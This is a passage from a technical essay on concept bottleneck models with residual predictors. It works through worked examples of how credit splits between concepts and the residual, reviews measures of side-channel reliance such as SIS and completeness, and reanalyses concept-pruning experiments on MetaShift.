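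If we now add an absolute-value (lasso) penalty to the concept part, its weight shrinks. When the objective is half the mean squared error plus λ times the absolute value of the weight, the weight falls to 1.5 − λ, so λ = 0.9 gives 0.6. The residual predictor then gets the weights (0.4, 1), and the total is again (1, 1).

The two hybrids make the same prediction for every input, but someone reading their concept weights would conclude that f₁ matters two and a half times as much in one as in the other. Neither weight equals 1, the amount the prediction changes when f₁ rises by 1 and f₂ stays the same. Yuksekgonul and colleagues allow for this when they note that the concept weights are unchanged in the hybrid but the "net effect of concepts may be different". Because the weights differ, setting the concept weight to zero removes 1.5 in one hybrid and 0.6 in the other.

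A penalty on the residual weights makes the totals differ, but only slightly if the penalty is small. Adding half of 0.01 times the squared residual weights to the objective gives a total of about (1.01, 0.98) when the concept weight is 1.5, and (1.00, 0.99) when it is 0.6. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the same value, 0.01, but its effect in their models also depends on the embedding scale and their different loss.

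Stopping early has a larger effect in this example. If the residual weights start at zero, the concept weight stays at 1.5 and plain gradient descent uses a step size of 1, the first step gives residual weights of (0, 0.75). The weight on f₁ stays at zero because the least-squares fit left the concept part's errors uncorrelated with f₁. Only the second step begins to offset the concept's weight, giving residual weights of (−0.375, 0.75). Stopping after one step would give a hybrid with total weights of (1.5, 0.75), in which the concept keeps its full weight but the predictions are still wrong.

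Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the strength of the concept penalty separately for each dataset. In their published models, it was 2,000 times stronger for HAM10000 than for ISIC, although both models use the same eight concepts. They chose it to suit the concept part, but in a hybrid it also affects how credit is split between the concepts and the residual predictor, because a sparser concept part tends to leave more for the residual predictor to fit.

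### Fitting both parts together

An alternative is to train the concept part and the residual predictor at the same time. Here "sequential" and "joint" refer to training these two parts, whereas Koh and colleagues use the terms for the concept network and the class predictor.

Without penalties, joint fitting has no unique solution in the two-feature problem. Any concept weight *w* fits equally well if the residual weights are (1 − *w*, 1), and which solution the optimiser finds depends on its starting point. If all the weights start at zero, f₁'s concept weight and residual weight both end at 0.5, because they multiply the same number and plain gradient descent therefore updates them equally at every step.

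A small penalty on the residual weights alone gives a different split. The solution with the lowest total loss leaves f₁ entirely to the concept part, so the concept weight approaches 1 and the residual weights approach (0, 1). This is arguably the most sensible split, because the concept weight equals the true coefficient.

| Fitting method | Concept weight on f₁ | Residual weights on f₁ and f₂ | Total | Variance explained by concept part alone |
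|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept first, no penalty | 1.5 | (−0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | 75% |
| Concept first, lasso penalty | 0.6 | (0.4, 1) | (1, 1) | 48% |
| Joint, no penalty, start at zero | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | 42% |
| Joint, tiny penalty on residual only | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 67% |

The last column corresponds to Wang and colleagues' π-score, which divides the share of variance that the interpretable part explains by the share that the full model explains. Here the full model explains 100 percent. Four hybrids with identical predictions have π-scores from 42 to 75 percent.

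The table also shows a drawback of joint fitting. The concept part is trained to predict in combination with the residual predictor, so it can predict less well alone than a concept part fitted first. Even a weight of 1, which looks sensible, explains less variance alone than a weight of 1.5.

Joint fitting becomes riskier when the concept part has a sparsity penalty. Suppose the objective includes a small penalty of λ times the absolute concept weight and another of μ/2 times the squared residual weights. The data still require the two weights on f₁ to add up to about 1, but the penalties alone decide how to divide it. Minimising

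**λ|w| + (μ/2)(1 − w)²**

gives w = 1 − λ/μ, or zero if λ is at least as large as μ. With μ = 0.01 and λ = 0.002, the concept weight is 0.8. With λ = 0.01 it is zero, and the residual predictor takes over f₁ completely, even though f₁ is half of the true formula. A sequential fit with such a weak penalty would have left the concept weight at 1.49.

PIE uses a joint objective of this kind:

**average loss(interpretable part + black-box part) + λ₁ × penalty on interpretable part + λ₂ × penalty on black-box part**

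The interpretable part is a sum of curves, one per feature, with a penalty weighted by λ₁ that drops whole features. The black box is a collection of small decision trees, with a penalty weighted by λ₂ that grows with the number of leaves and the size of their outputs. Each training round updates the curves with the trees held fixed and adds one tree to the black box. An infinite λ₂ removes the black box, while an infinite λ₁ leaves the prediction entirely to it. Wang and colleagues contrast this alternating training with an earlier method that builds the interpretable model first and then the black box, in a single pass. PCBM-h uses the same order as that earlier method.

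Cross-validation sets λ₁ and λ₂ by testing different values on held-out data. This can find the values that predict best, but it can't distinguish between splits of credit that predict equally well. Wang and colleagues define the black-box term as the part of a prediction that no sum of single-feature contributions can express. But decision trees can also represent single-feature effects, so the penalty is needed to keep those effects out of the black-box term.

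The same choice arises when a concept model learns its residual inside a neural network. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) argues that sequential training becomes impractical once a model has a residual layer. The paper uses what it calls semi-independent training, in which the class predictor receives the true concept labels and only the residual layer learns from the class loss. This stops the class labels from distorting the concepts, but the residual layer can still learn information that the concepts already provide. To reduce this overlap, the researchers apply whitening at every training step, which makes the concept and residual outputs uncorrelated.

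*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models the concepts and the residual jointly and learns how they vary together. On a set of animal photographs with some concepts left out, its models beat a linear classifier that receives the true values of the remaining concepts. The paper takes this as a sign that the residual may capture complementary information. The result suggests that the predictions use information beyond the listed concepts, but it can't show how much the residual duplicates them. For example, in the two-feature problem, all four hybrids beat the best predictor based on f₁ alone, yet three of them also put some weight on f₁ in the residual.

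### Fixing the split by orthogonalisation

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein solve the identifiability problem by assigning to the readable part whatever a linear regression on the readable features can explain. During training, their orthogonalisation cell regresses the deep network's learned features on the readable features and passes on only what the regression leaves unexplained. Rügamer and colleagues prove that this makes the linear effects identifiable. The software package that *deepregression* (2021) describes orthogonalises by default whenever the two parts share inputs. The deep network then cannot learn the linear effect of a single shared feature, but it can still learn interactions between features.

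Doing this during training causes problems when batches are small. If a batch has fewer examples than there are readable features, a regression on those features can fit any values in the batch perfectly, so nothing remains for the deep network. In a hybrid with 170 concepts and batches of 128 images, the residual predictor would therefore learn nothing. Rügamer also shows that the predictions for one example depend on which others are in its batch, with an extra error that shrinks only in inverse proportion to the batch size.

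His alternative, post-hoc orthogonalisation, trains the model without any constraint and moves the credit afterwards. In the terms of a PCBM-h, it has two steps:

1. Regress the residual predictor's output on the concept scores, using the training images.
2. Add the resulting coefficients to the concept weights, and subtract the same amount from the residual predictor's output.

The adjustment subtracts a quantity from the residual output and adds it to the concept part, so the predictions stay the same. In the two-feature problem with the lasso penalty, the residual output is 0.4f₁ + f₂. Regressing it on f₁ gives a slope of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the concept weight rises from 0.6 to 1.5 and the residual weights become (−0.5, 1). The other rows of the table end with the same weights. Fitting the concept first without a penalty needs no adjustment, because least squares already leaves a remainder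 that is uncorrelated with f₁.

This split is unique, but the rule that produces it is a convention. The rule credits the concept with everything it could predict, including the part of f₂ that tends to occur with it. If f₂ is an unlisted sign of melanoma, the weight on "irregular streaks" partly reflects that other sign. A weight of 1.5 is right for judging how well the listed concepts can do alone, but 1 is right for predicting what happens when only the streaks change.

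The algebra also implies other drawbacks of applying the procedure to a PCBM-h. The added coefficients are generally nonzero for every concept, so the concept part would no longer be sparse or give a short list of reasons. Removing the residual predictor would no longer restore the original PCBM. The rule also assigns more of the prediction to the concepts as the number of independent concept vectors grows. If there are as many of these vectors as the embedding has entries, the concept scores determine the whole embedding, and the residual predictor's entire output moves into the concept part, even if the vectors are random directions.

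## Measuring how much of a prediction comes from the residual

Many splits between concepts and residual give the same predictions, so the concept weights of a PCBM-h don't show how much the model depends on its residual predictor. Researchers have tried to measure that dependence by removing the residual and counting changed predictions, by estimating how much the concepts reveal about the class, and by adding up each part's weights or scores. These measures can give very different results for the same model.

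### Agreement with and without the residual

The simplest measure is the share of images on which a PCBM and its hybrid predict the same class. Yuksekgonul and colleagues examined this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with models that used 170 Broden concepts. They grouped images by the PCBM's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class. At high confidence, the PCBM was usually right and the hybrid usually predicted the same class. Most changes in the predicted class occurred at low confidence, where the PCBM was often wrong. The residual predictor also changed the confidence less when the PCBM was more confident.

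They conclude that the residual predictor "intervenes only when the prediction is wrong, and fixes mistakes". The published accuracies allow a partial check. Adding the residual predictor can fix a wrong prediction, break a right one, or switch one wrong class for another. The accuracy gain is the share fixed minus the share broken, so

**share changed = accuracy gain + 2 × share broken + share switched**

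The last two terms can't be negative, so the share of changed predictions is at least as large as the accuracy gain. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rises from 52.0 to 68.0 percent, so the residual predictor changes at least 16.0 percent of predictions.

Accuracy also gives an upper limit, because the models necessarily agree wherever both are right. With accuracies of 52 and 68 percent, both must be right on at least 20 percent of images, so at most 80 percent of predictions can change. The same arithmetic works for the other tasks with published accuracies:

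| Task and concepts | PCBM accuracy | PCBM-h accuracy | Fewest predictions changed | Most predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled concepts | 77.7% | 87.1% | 9.4% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, text concepts | 83.3% | 87.4% | 4.1% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100, labelled concepts | 52.0% | 68.0% | 16.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, text concepts | 60.0% | 69.1% | 9.1% | 70.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 58.8% | 61.0% | 2.2% | 80.2% |

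A small accuracy gain doesn't imply a small role for the residual predictor. On the birds, a gain of 2.2 points could come from a residual predictor that changes most of the answers but corrects only slightly more than it makes wrong. The results for the skin lesions and COCO-Stuff set no limits on how many answers change, because AUROC and mean average precision depend on how a model ranks images, not on which class it picks.

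If the residual predictor only fixed mistakes, the share changed would equal the lower limit. For that claim to hold on CIFAR-100, the hybrid would have to repeat the PCBM's wrong answer on every one of the 32 percent of images it misclassifies, although 98 other wrong classes are available. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Yuksekgonul and colleagues make a weaker claim that is easier to believe, that the hybrid changes predictions "mostly" when the PCBM is likely to be mistaken.

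Even the weaker version is partly a consequence of adding scores before a softmax. If the concept part gives a lesion a malignant score of 0.5 and a benign score of 0, and the residual predictor adds −1 to the malignant score, the probability of malignancy falls from 62 to 38 percent and the answer changes. If the malignant score is 5 instead, the same −1 lowers the probability from 99.3 to 98.2 percent and the answer stays the same. Almost any residual predictor, even one with random outputs, would therefore change mostly low-confidence predictions, which are more often wrong. Shuffling the residual outputs among the images and repeating the analysis would show how much of the pattern comes from this effect. The accuracy gain is better evidence that the residual predictor helps, since random outputs would not produce it.

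Agreement also doesn't measure any effect of the residual predictor that leaves the predicted class the same. If the residual predictor raises the probability of the right class from 51 to 99 percent, the prediction counts as unchanged.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra turned agreement into a general measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). They describe every model with a side channel in the same way. One function maps the input *x* to concepts *c*, another maps it to a side-channel output *z*, and a third predicts the class *y* from both. The full model computes

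**p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(z | x) × p(y | c, z)**

where the sum runs over all values of *c* and *z*. Bottleneck mode uses the same formula but replaces p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input. The image can then influence the prediction only through the concepts. The score is

**SIS = share of inputs on which the full model and bottleneck mode predict the same class**

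A model that always makes the same prediction without its side channel has an SIS of 100 percent. In a PCBM-h, each image has one set of concept scores and one residual output, so the sum has a single term.

One way to get p(z) is to average the side channel's outputs over the training images. When the output is an embedding, Debot and Marra use the average embedding, because combining the predictions for every training image's embedding would take too long. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead drop the residual predictor, which is the same as setting its output to zero. Both methods are forms of bottleneck mode, but they can give different scores.

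A residual predictor that adds 1.0 to the malignant score of every lesion provides no information about any particular image. Replacing it with its average changes nothing, so SIS is 100 percent. Replacing it with zero, however, changes every lesion with a total malignant score between 0 and 1 from malignant to benign. A PCBM-h can easily contain an offset like this because its residual predictor has a constant for each class. The average is therefore the better replacement for measuring how much image-specific information the residual predictor supplies, while zero is the right one for comparing the hybrid with the original PCBM. The limits in the table above apply only to the comparison with the original PCBM.

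SIS is a proportion, so its precision depends on the number of test inputs, *n*. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any underlying distribution as long as the inputs are independent draws from it:

**P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)**

Their example is a measured SIS of 60 percent on 1,000 inputs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 62 percent. That interval is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.043 for 1,000 inputs, so the interval runs from about 55.7 to 64.3 percent. With 1,000 inputs, the inequality only limits the chance of an error above 2 points to at most 90 percent, and it requires about 4,600 inputs for a 95 percent interval of ±2 points. The usual normal approximation gives ±3 points for 1,000 inputs, which is still wider than the printed interval. For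 the 500 test images that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for ISIC, Hoeffding's inequality would give ±6.1 points.

SIS is easy to understand and compute, but a high value can be misleading when one class is common. Of those 500 ISIC images, 400 are benign. Two unrelated models that each classify 80 percent of lesions as benign would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of them by chance. Debot and Marra had a similar problem with a task that has 19 possible answers, each with its own yes-or-no output. Two models that give different answers still match on 17 of the 19 outputs, so scoring each output separately would give 89 percent agreement. Debot and Marra therefore counted an input as a match only if every output agreed.

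SIS also counts everything that passes through the concept scores as concept use, including leaked information about the class. To limit leakage, Debot and Marra round each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the class predictor. A PCBM passes on the full signed numbers, so a PCBM-h could have a high SIS because its concept scores carry a lot of unnamed information. The leakage measures of Parisini and colleagues don't capture the residual predictor's contribution, however large it is, because a PCBM and its hybrid have identical concept scores and so get identical leakage values.

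### Completeness scores

An older approach asks how much of the information needed for the task is in the concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define completeness as

**C = I(class; concepts) / I(class; concepts and input)**

where I is mutual information. A value of 1 means that someone who knows the concepts learns nothing more about the class from the image. A value of 0 means that the concepts are useless for the task.

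Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for images, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them with a model that has a side channel of additional, unnamed binary concepts. They train a small extra network to guess the side channel's output from the named concepts. The estimate compares how well the model predicts the class in two conditions:

**C ≈ [H(class) + average log-probability with the guessed side channel] / [H(class) + average log-probability with the real side channel]**

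H(class) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing anything, and the log-probabilities are for the correct class. If the guessed side channel works as well as the real one, C is 1, which means the concepts already contained whatever the side channel added.

Havasi and colleagues tested the completeness score by hiding some of the concepts during training. One task was to compute an early-warning score from 0 to 15 for hospital patients. The 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", came from five vital signs, and together they determine the early-warning score. Completeness rose towards 1 as they added groups of concepts, on both this task and the bird dataset. On the birds, it reached 1 before the accuracy of predictions from the true concepts stopped rising. They attribute this to concepts that describe things the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Such a concept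 helps when a person supplies its true value, but it can't replace anything the model could have read from the image.

Mutual information is harder to interpret than a share of predictions, which is one of Debot and Marra's objections. Suppose benign and malignant lesions are equally common, and predictions from the concepts are right 90 percent of the time while predictions from the full model are right 99 percent of the time. Suppose also that errors are equally likely in both classes and that every prediction's confidence equals the corresponding accuracy. The concepts then provide 0.53 bits of information about the class and the full model 0.92 bits, so completeness, the ratio of the two, is 58 percent. But the two sets of predictions must agree on 89 to 91 percent of lesions. A reader who took both percentages as the share that comes from concepts would conclude from completeness that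 the model relies heavily on the residual, and from the agreement rate that it relies on it very little.

The more serious objection is that completeness can be 1 when the model does not use its concepts. Havasi and colleagues present the score as a measure of how much a model relies on its side channel, and they take heavy reliance as a sign of missing concepts. Debot and Marra give a counterexample in which the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, and a linear layer receives them together with one side-channel neuron. Training has set every concept weight to zero, so the neuron alone determines the prediction. Completeness is still 1 because the neuron's output can be guessed from the concepts. The problem is visible in SIS, since in bottleneck mode this model gives the same answer for every input. With two equally common classes, its SIS would be about 50 percent.

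The two measures differ because completeness replaces the side channel with a guess based on the image's concepts, while SIS replaces it with a value that is the same for all images. In the counterexample, the guess restores all the information the neuron carried.

By definition, completeness depends only on the data and the concept list, so a PCBM-h would have the same true completeness if someone set all its concept weights to zero. The score is useful for deciding whether to look for more concepts, but it can't show whether a model uses the ones it has. Most PCBM tasks also lack true concept labels. Using the continuous concept scores instead would give a completeness near 1 whenever those scores determine the embedding, and scores along enough random directions can determine it too.

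### Shares of weights and class scores

In a linear model, one can compare the weights. Debot and Marra do this for a linear residual model, in which the concepts and a set of side-channel neurons feed into one linear layer. The model predicts whether a face in CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, is labelled "young". In one version, many of the ten largest weights were on side-channel neurons, which have no names. A second version, trained with a penalty on side-channel use, had its large weights on concepts such as grey hair. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy, 84.94 and 84.75 percent, so one could not detect this difference from accuracy alone.

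A share of total weight, however, depends on the units of the inputs. If a side-channel neuron's output becomes ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, the predictions stay the same but the side channel's share of the weight falls. This matters for a PCBM-h because its concept scores have arbitrary units. The score formula divides by the squared length of the concept vector, so doubling that length halves the score, and the concept weight has to double to keep the same predictions. In a PCBM, the SVM sets the length based on how far apart the example images with and without the concept are. The weight on "flower" can therefore be large because of the images someone chose to define flowers.

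Comparing the two parts' class scores on each image avoids this problem, since both are in the same units, but it raises another. The softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so adding the same number to every class doesn't change the prediction. Suppose the concept part gives three classes the scores (2, 1, 0) and the residual predictor gives them (5, 5.5, 4.5). The totals are (7, 6.5, 4.5), so the model predicts the first class. The residual predictor seems to supply 5 of that class's 7 points, or 71 percent.

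Most of those points are common to all three classes. To remove them, subtract each part's average over the classes:

**centred score = class score − average score over all classes**

The concept part becomes (1, 0, −1) and the residual (0, 0.5, −0.5). The residual predictor now contributes nothing to the winner's score and favours the second class. The first class leads the second by 0.5 points, with the concept part contributing 1 and the residual predictor −0.5. Splitting the lead over the runner-up between the two parts gives a clear answer for a single image. It also provides information that SIS leaves out, since SIS records only whether removing the residual predictor would change the winner. As with SIS, and for the same reason, one should first subtract each part's average over the training images if the aim is to measure image-specific information.

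Turning such contributions into one percentage for a whole dataset is harder, because the two parts can overlap or cancel. One candidate is variance, the amount by which each part's output varies across images:

**Var(total) = Var(concept part) + Var(residual) + 2 × Cov(concept part, residual)**

The two-feature problem from the previous section shows how the terms behave. Its target is f₁ + f₂, the concept list contains only f₁, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. The hybrids below all make the same predictions. The last is an extreme case, added here, in which the residual predictor cancels two thirds of the concept's contribution. Each column gives a percentage of the total variance.

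| Concept weight on f₁ | Residual weights on f₁ and f₂ | Concept part | Residual | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 1) | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | 300% | 100% | −300% |

With a concept weight of 0.6, the concept's share is 12 percent if the covariance term goes to the residual predictor and 48 percent if it goes to the concept. The π-score of Wang and colleagues uses the second rule, which is why this hybrid scored 48 percent earlier. In the last row, each part varies at least as much as the total, so no division into shares between 0 and 100 percent describes the prediction accurately. Reporting all three terms is more informative than reporting one share, because a large negative covariance shows that the residual predictor counteracts the concept part.

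### Side-channel use when the concepts are sufficient

Debot and Marra applied SIS to five kinds of model on two tasks. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a face was labelled male, young or attractive, using the remaining facial attributes as concepts. Those attributes are not sufficient for the task. On MNIST-Addition, the models predicted the sum of two handwritten digits from their images. The concepts were the identities of the two digits, which are sufficient to determine the sum.

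When the training objective rewarded only accuracy, the models had low SIS on both tasks. This is unsurprising on CelebA, where the side channel had information to add. On MNIST-Addition, it had none to add beyond the two digits, yet even the models that pass the concepts through a neural network, and so could have learned to add, relied heavily on it. When Debot and Marra penalised side-channel use during training, the same kinds of model reached high accuracy almost without it. So the models didn't need the side channel, and most likely relied on it because the original objective rewarded accuracy equally whether they used the concepts or the side channel.

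Models with a linear class predictor needed the side channel on MNIST-Addition. They were either very accurate with a very low SIS or very inaccurate with a high SIS. Debot and Marra explain this with the earlier exclusive-or problem, where a class applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor cannot solve this problem from the concepts alone. The side channel can supply two extra features, "first concept without the second" and "second without the first", and a weighted sum of those solves it. These features only combine information about the image that the concepts already contain.

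Addition has the same obstacle. Consider the output for "the sum is 5" and the digit pairs (2, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The output should be yes for the first two pairs and no for the last two. A linear predictor adds a fixed amount to the score for each digit in each position. Together, the first two pairs use the same four amounts as the last two, so their scores add up to the same total. The predictor therefore can't put the first two pairs above the threshold and the last two below it.

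This result depends on the separate yes-or-no output for each sum. A PCBM picks the class with the highest score, and for addition that makes a linear predictor sufficient. If the digits are *a* and *b*, the scores

**score for sum s = 2s(a + b) − s²**

are linear in the concepts, and the highest one always belongs to the correct sum. For the digits 2 and 3, the score is 24 for a sum of 4, 25 for 5 and 24 for 6. The exclusive-or obstacle remains for tasks with two classes, such as benign and malignant, where choosing the higher score is the same as applying a threshold.

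Debot and Marra do not report these scores for a PCBM-h, but they explain how it fits their framework, with the residual predictor's output as the side channel. The most similar model they measure is their linear residual model, whose class score is also the sum of a linear concept part and a side-channel part. Its low SIS seems to contradict the claim by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that the residual predictor acts only when the concepts are insufficient.

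The fitting procedures differ enough to explain much of the conflict. In the linear residual model, the weights on the concepts and the side channel train at the same time, so the side channel can learn what the concepts could have predicted. In a PCBM-h, the concept part trains first, and the residual predictor then learns mainly from the images that the concept part predicts badly. Debot and Marra's side channel is also more powerful. It is a small neural network that can compute exclusive-or features, while the residual predictor of a PCBM-h is linear and can use such a feature only if the frozen embedding already encodes it linearly.

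Training the concept part to predict on its own may not keep side-channel use low when the concepts are insufficient. Debot and Marra tested a variant on CelebA that adds the outputs of a concept part and a side channel. One training loss teaches the concept part to predict the class alone, as in a PCBM-h, and another trains the side channel. This raised SIS only slightly. Unlike in a PCBM-h, the concept part is a neural network and both parts train during the same run, but the result is consistent with the CIFAR-100 figures, where a residual predictor fitted second still changes at least 16 percent of predictions.

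Espinosa Zarlenga provides some evidence that a sufficient set of concepts helps even when the parts train together. With all 112 bird concepts available, every leaky model he tested became more accurate when he supplied true concept values, including models that had not improved with an incomplete set. The improvement was minimal for one version of the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by vectors instead of a single number. If corrections improve a model's accuracy, the model uses its concepts to some extent, but it may also use the side channel.

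For a PCBM-h, the two papers are compatible if "needed" means that the concept part as fitted makes mistakes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesized, more specifically, that the residual predictor compensates for what is missing from the concept bank. Agreement scores can't confirm this, because the concept part may also fail if a linear predictor can't combine the concepts correctly or if the sparsity penalty has removed useful weights. One way to tell these explanations apart is to refit the concept part on the same scores, first with a weaker penalty and then with a non-linear predictor. If either version matches the hybrid's performance, the concept scores already contained enough information for the task, though with continuous scores some of it may be leaked information unrelated to the concepts' names.

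## Editing concept weights across the whole model

Pruning a concept in a plain PCBM removes the concept score's entire contribution to a class. In a hybrid, the effect also depends on what the residual predictor has learned about that concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested edits on both models in two experiments. The hybrid gained less than the plain PCBM in one, and the gains were almost equal in the other. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated both experiments in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and found no meaningful gain for the plain PCBM in either.

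### Pruning and rescaling

In the earlier example, where tables always appear with dogs in the training data, pruning sets the weight of the "dog" concept for the "table" class to zero. It leaves every other weight unchanged, including those of "dog" for other classes.

If the pruned weight was large, the "table" score may now be too low to compete with the other classes. Prune-and-normalise corrects for this by increasing the class's remaining weights:

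**new weight = old weight × (1 + sum of absolute pruned weights / sum of absolute remaining weights)**

In an invented example, the class "table" has weights of 2 for "dog", 1.5 for "wood" and 0.5 for "drawer". Pruning "dog" removes 2 and leaves 2, so the remaining weights are multiplied by 1 + 2/2 = 2. The weight on "wood" becomes 3 and the weight on "drawer" becomes 1, which restores the original total of 4. Neither edit needs any images. For simplicity, Yuksekgonul and colleagues edited only positive weights in their experiments.

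Pruning a positive dog weight can raise the "table" score only on images whose dog score is negative. With a weight of 2, for example, pruning raises the "table" score by 1 if the dog score is −0.5 and lowers it by 1 if the dog score is 0.5. A photograph without a dog can have a positive or negative dog score, because zero isn't the border between "dog" and "no dog". Rescaling can help on many more images, because it raises the "table" score wherever the remaining concepts add up to a positive contribution. Some of those images may not show tables, so rescaling can also create false "table" predictions.

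### The same edit in a hybrid

The two-feature example shows what pruning does when there is a residual predictor. Let f₁, the only listed concept, now stand for the dog. All four hybrids in the earlier table have total weights of (1, 1), so each output rises by 1 when f₁ rises by 1 and f₂ stays the same. Pruning removes the concept weight but leaves the residual weight on f₁:

| Fitting method | Concept weight removed | Effect of f₁ before pruning | Effect of f₁ after pruning |
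|---|---|---|---|
| Concept first, no penalty | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Concept first, lasso penalty | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Joint, no penalty, start at zero | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Joint, tiny penalty on residual only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the lasso penalty, 40 percent of the dog's effect remains after the edit. Without the penalty, the residual predictor had learned a weight of −0.5 to offset the excess in the concept's weight of 1.5. Pruning removes the concept's weight but leaves the −0.5, so a dog now counts against "table". The concept weight is zero in all four cases, so inspecting the concept weights alone would not show how much of the dog's effect remains.

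A small gain from pruning doesn't necessarily mean the edited model is worse. Suppose we apply the model to photographs in which the dog is irrelevant, so the right output is f₂ alone, and the two features are no longer correlated. Pruning reduces the unpenalised hybrid's mean squared error from 1 to 0.25. For the plain PCBM with the same concept weight, it reduces the error from 3.25 to 1. The plain model's error falls by three times as much but is still four times as high after pruning, because the model has no access to f₂.

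Refitting the residual predictor on the original training data would undo the edit. If *M* is the best linear map for those data and *W′* holds the edited concept weights, an unpenalised residual predictor trained to completion learns *R = M − W′A*, so the sum *W′A + R* is *M* again. In the example, the concept weight stays at zero and the residual weights become (1, 1), which restores the dog's full effect through weights that have no names. Adding a small penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the squared residual weights only lowers the refitted weights to about (0.99, 0.99).

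The same thing happens if someone prunes a PCBM before adding the residual predictor, so the edit has to come last. Refitting on new photographs that show tables without dogs is different, because using the cue then no longer lowers the training loss.

*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead removes a concept by approximating the model that training without it would have produced, which avoids retraining. That would be the wrong goal for a hybrid with an unpenalised residual predictor, because a hybrid trained without the dog concept would still use the dog as much as before, through the embedding.

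### Ten shifts with a known cue

MetaShift is a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else appears in them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it to build ten scenarios in which a known cue stops being useful. Each is a five-class task, such as telling apart beaches, computers, motorcycles, stoves and tables. One class always appears with a particular object or animal in training and a different one in testing. For example, tables appear with dogs in training and with cats in testing.

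The backbone was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and the concepts came from Broden. For the affected class, the researchers pruned the concept for the object that appeared with it in training, with and without rescaling. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on photographs from the test setting and evaluated it on other photographs held out from that setting.

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and normalised | Fine-tuned |
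|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM accuracy | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| PCBM gain | | 0.029 | 0.093 | 0.202 |
| PCBM-h accuracy | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |
| PCBM-h gain | | 0.017 | 0.058 | 0.190 |

Prune-and-normalise achieved 46 percent of the gain from fine-tuning in the plain PCBM and 31 percent in the hybrid. Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain that the hybrid may have gained less because its residual predictor may still contain information about the cue.

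The results for the individual scenarios support this explanation less than the printed averages do. When averaged, they show that pruning alone raised the plain PCBM's accuracy by 0.019, not the printed 0.029, and this gain is almost the same as the hybrid's 0.017. If the residual predictor had preserved much of the cue's influence, pruning alone should have helped the hybrid clearly less. Nearly all of the difference between the two models' gains comes from the rescaling step, which added 0.073 to the plain model's accuracy and 0.041 to the hybrid's. (The scenario results also give an average of 0.845 for the fine-tuned hybrid, not the printed 0.861, and the lower figure fits the printed gain of 0.190.)

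The two models share their concept weights and concept scores, so an edit changes the class score of a given image by the same amount in both. But the models differ in how far the correct class's score was below the top score before the edit. If the residual predictor makes the gaps between class scores larger, the same change will correct fewer predictions, even when the residual predictor encodes no information about dogs. A direct test would be to remove the dog direction from the residual weights as well and measure whether the hybrid's gain grows.

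The next table gives accuracy in percent for each scenario, before and after prune-and-normalise.

| Class and companion, training → test | PCBM before | PCBM after | PCBM-h before | PCBM-h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, dog → cat | 76 | 76 | 76 | 78 |
| Bed, cat → dog | 68 | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| Table, dog → cat | 52 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| Table, cat → dog | 66 | 74 | 54 | 64 |
| Table, books → dog | 60 | 78 | 66 | 76 |
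| Table, books → cat | 62 | 80 | 76 | 82 |
| Car, dog → cat | 71.8 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Car, cat → dog | 62 | 84 | 64 | 74 |
| Cow, dog → cat | 77.8 | 77.8 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Keyboard, dog → cat | 62 | 72 | 40 | 56 |

The accuracies almost certainly cover only the affected class. The test sets had 50 images per class, and almost every figure is a multiple of 2 percent. The exceptions are consistent with accuracies computed on 39 photographs of cars and 36 of cows. With 50 images, each image changes the accuracy by 2 points, and the standard error at 66 percent accuracy is 6.7 points. The standard error of a gain is smaller because the edited and unedited models are tested on the same images, but a 10-point gain is a net gain of only five images and has a standard error of at least 4 points.

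The plain PCBM gained more from editing than the hybrid in six scenarios, gained less in three and tied in one. On average it gained 3.5 points more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from the ten differences of about −0.9 to 7.8. That interval is probably too narrow, because the two scenarios with books share a training set-up. The experiment therefore suggests that editing helps a hybrid less, but doesn't establish it.

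The residual predictor's effect varied widely between scenarios. For keyboards, which appeared with dogs in training and with cats in testing, adding the residual predictor lowered accuracy from 62 to 40 percent. It may well have learned something about dogs from the training images. Editing raised the hybrid's accuracy to 56 percent, still below the unedited PCBM's 62 percent. For tables, which appeared with books in training and with cats in testing, adding the residual predictor raised accuracy from 62 to 76 percent.

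For beds that appeared first with dogs, neither pruning nor rescaling changed the plain PCBM's accuracy. The elastic net may have given "dog" little or no weight for that class, leaving almost nothing to prune. The model could still have used dogs as a cue through concepts that overlap with "dog".

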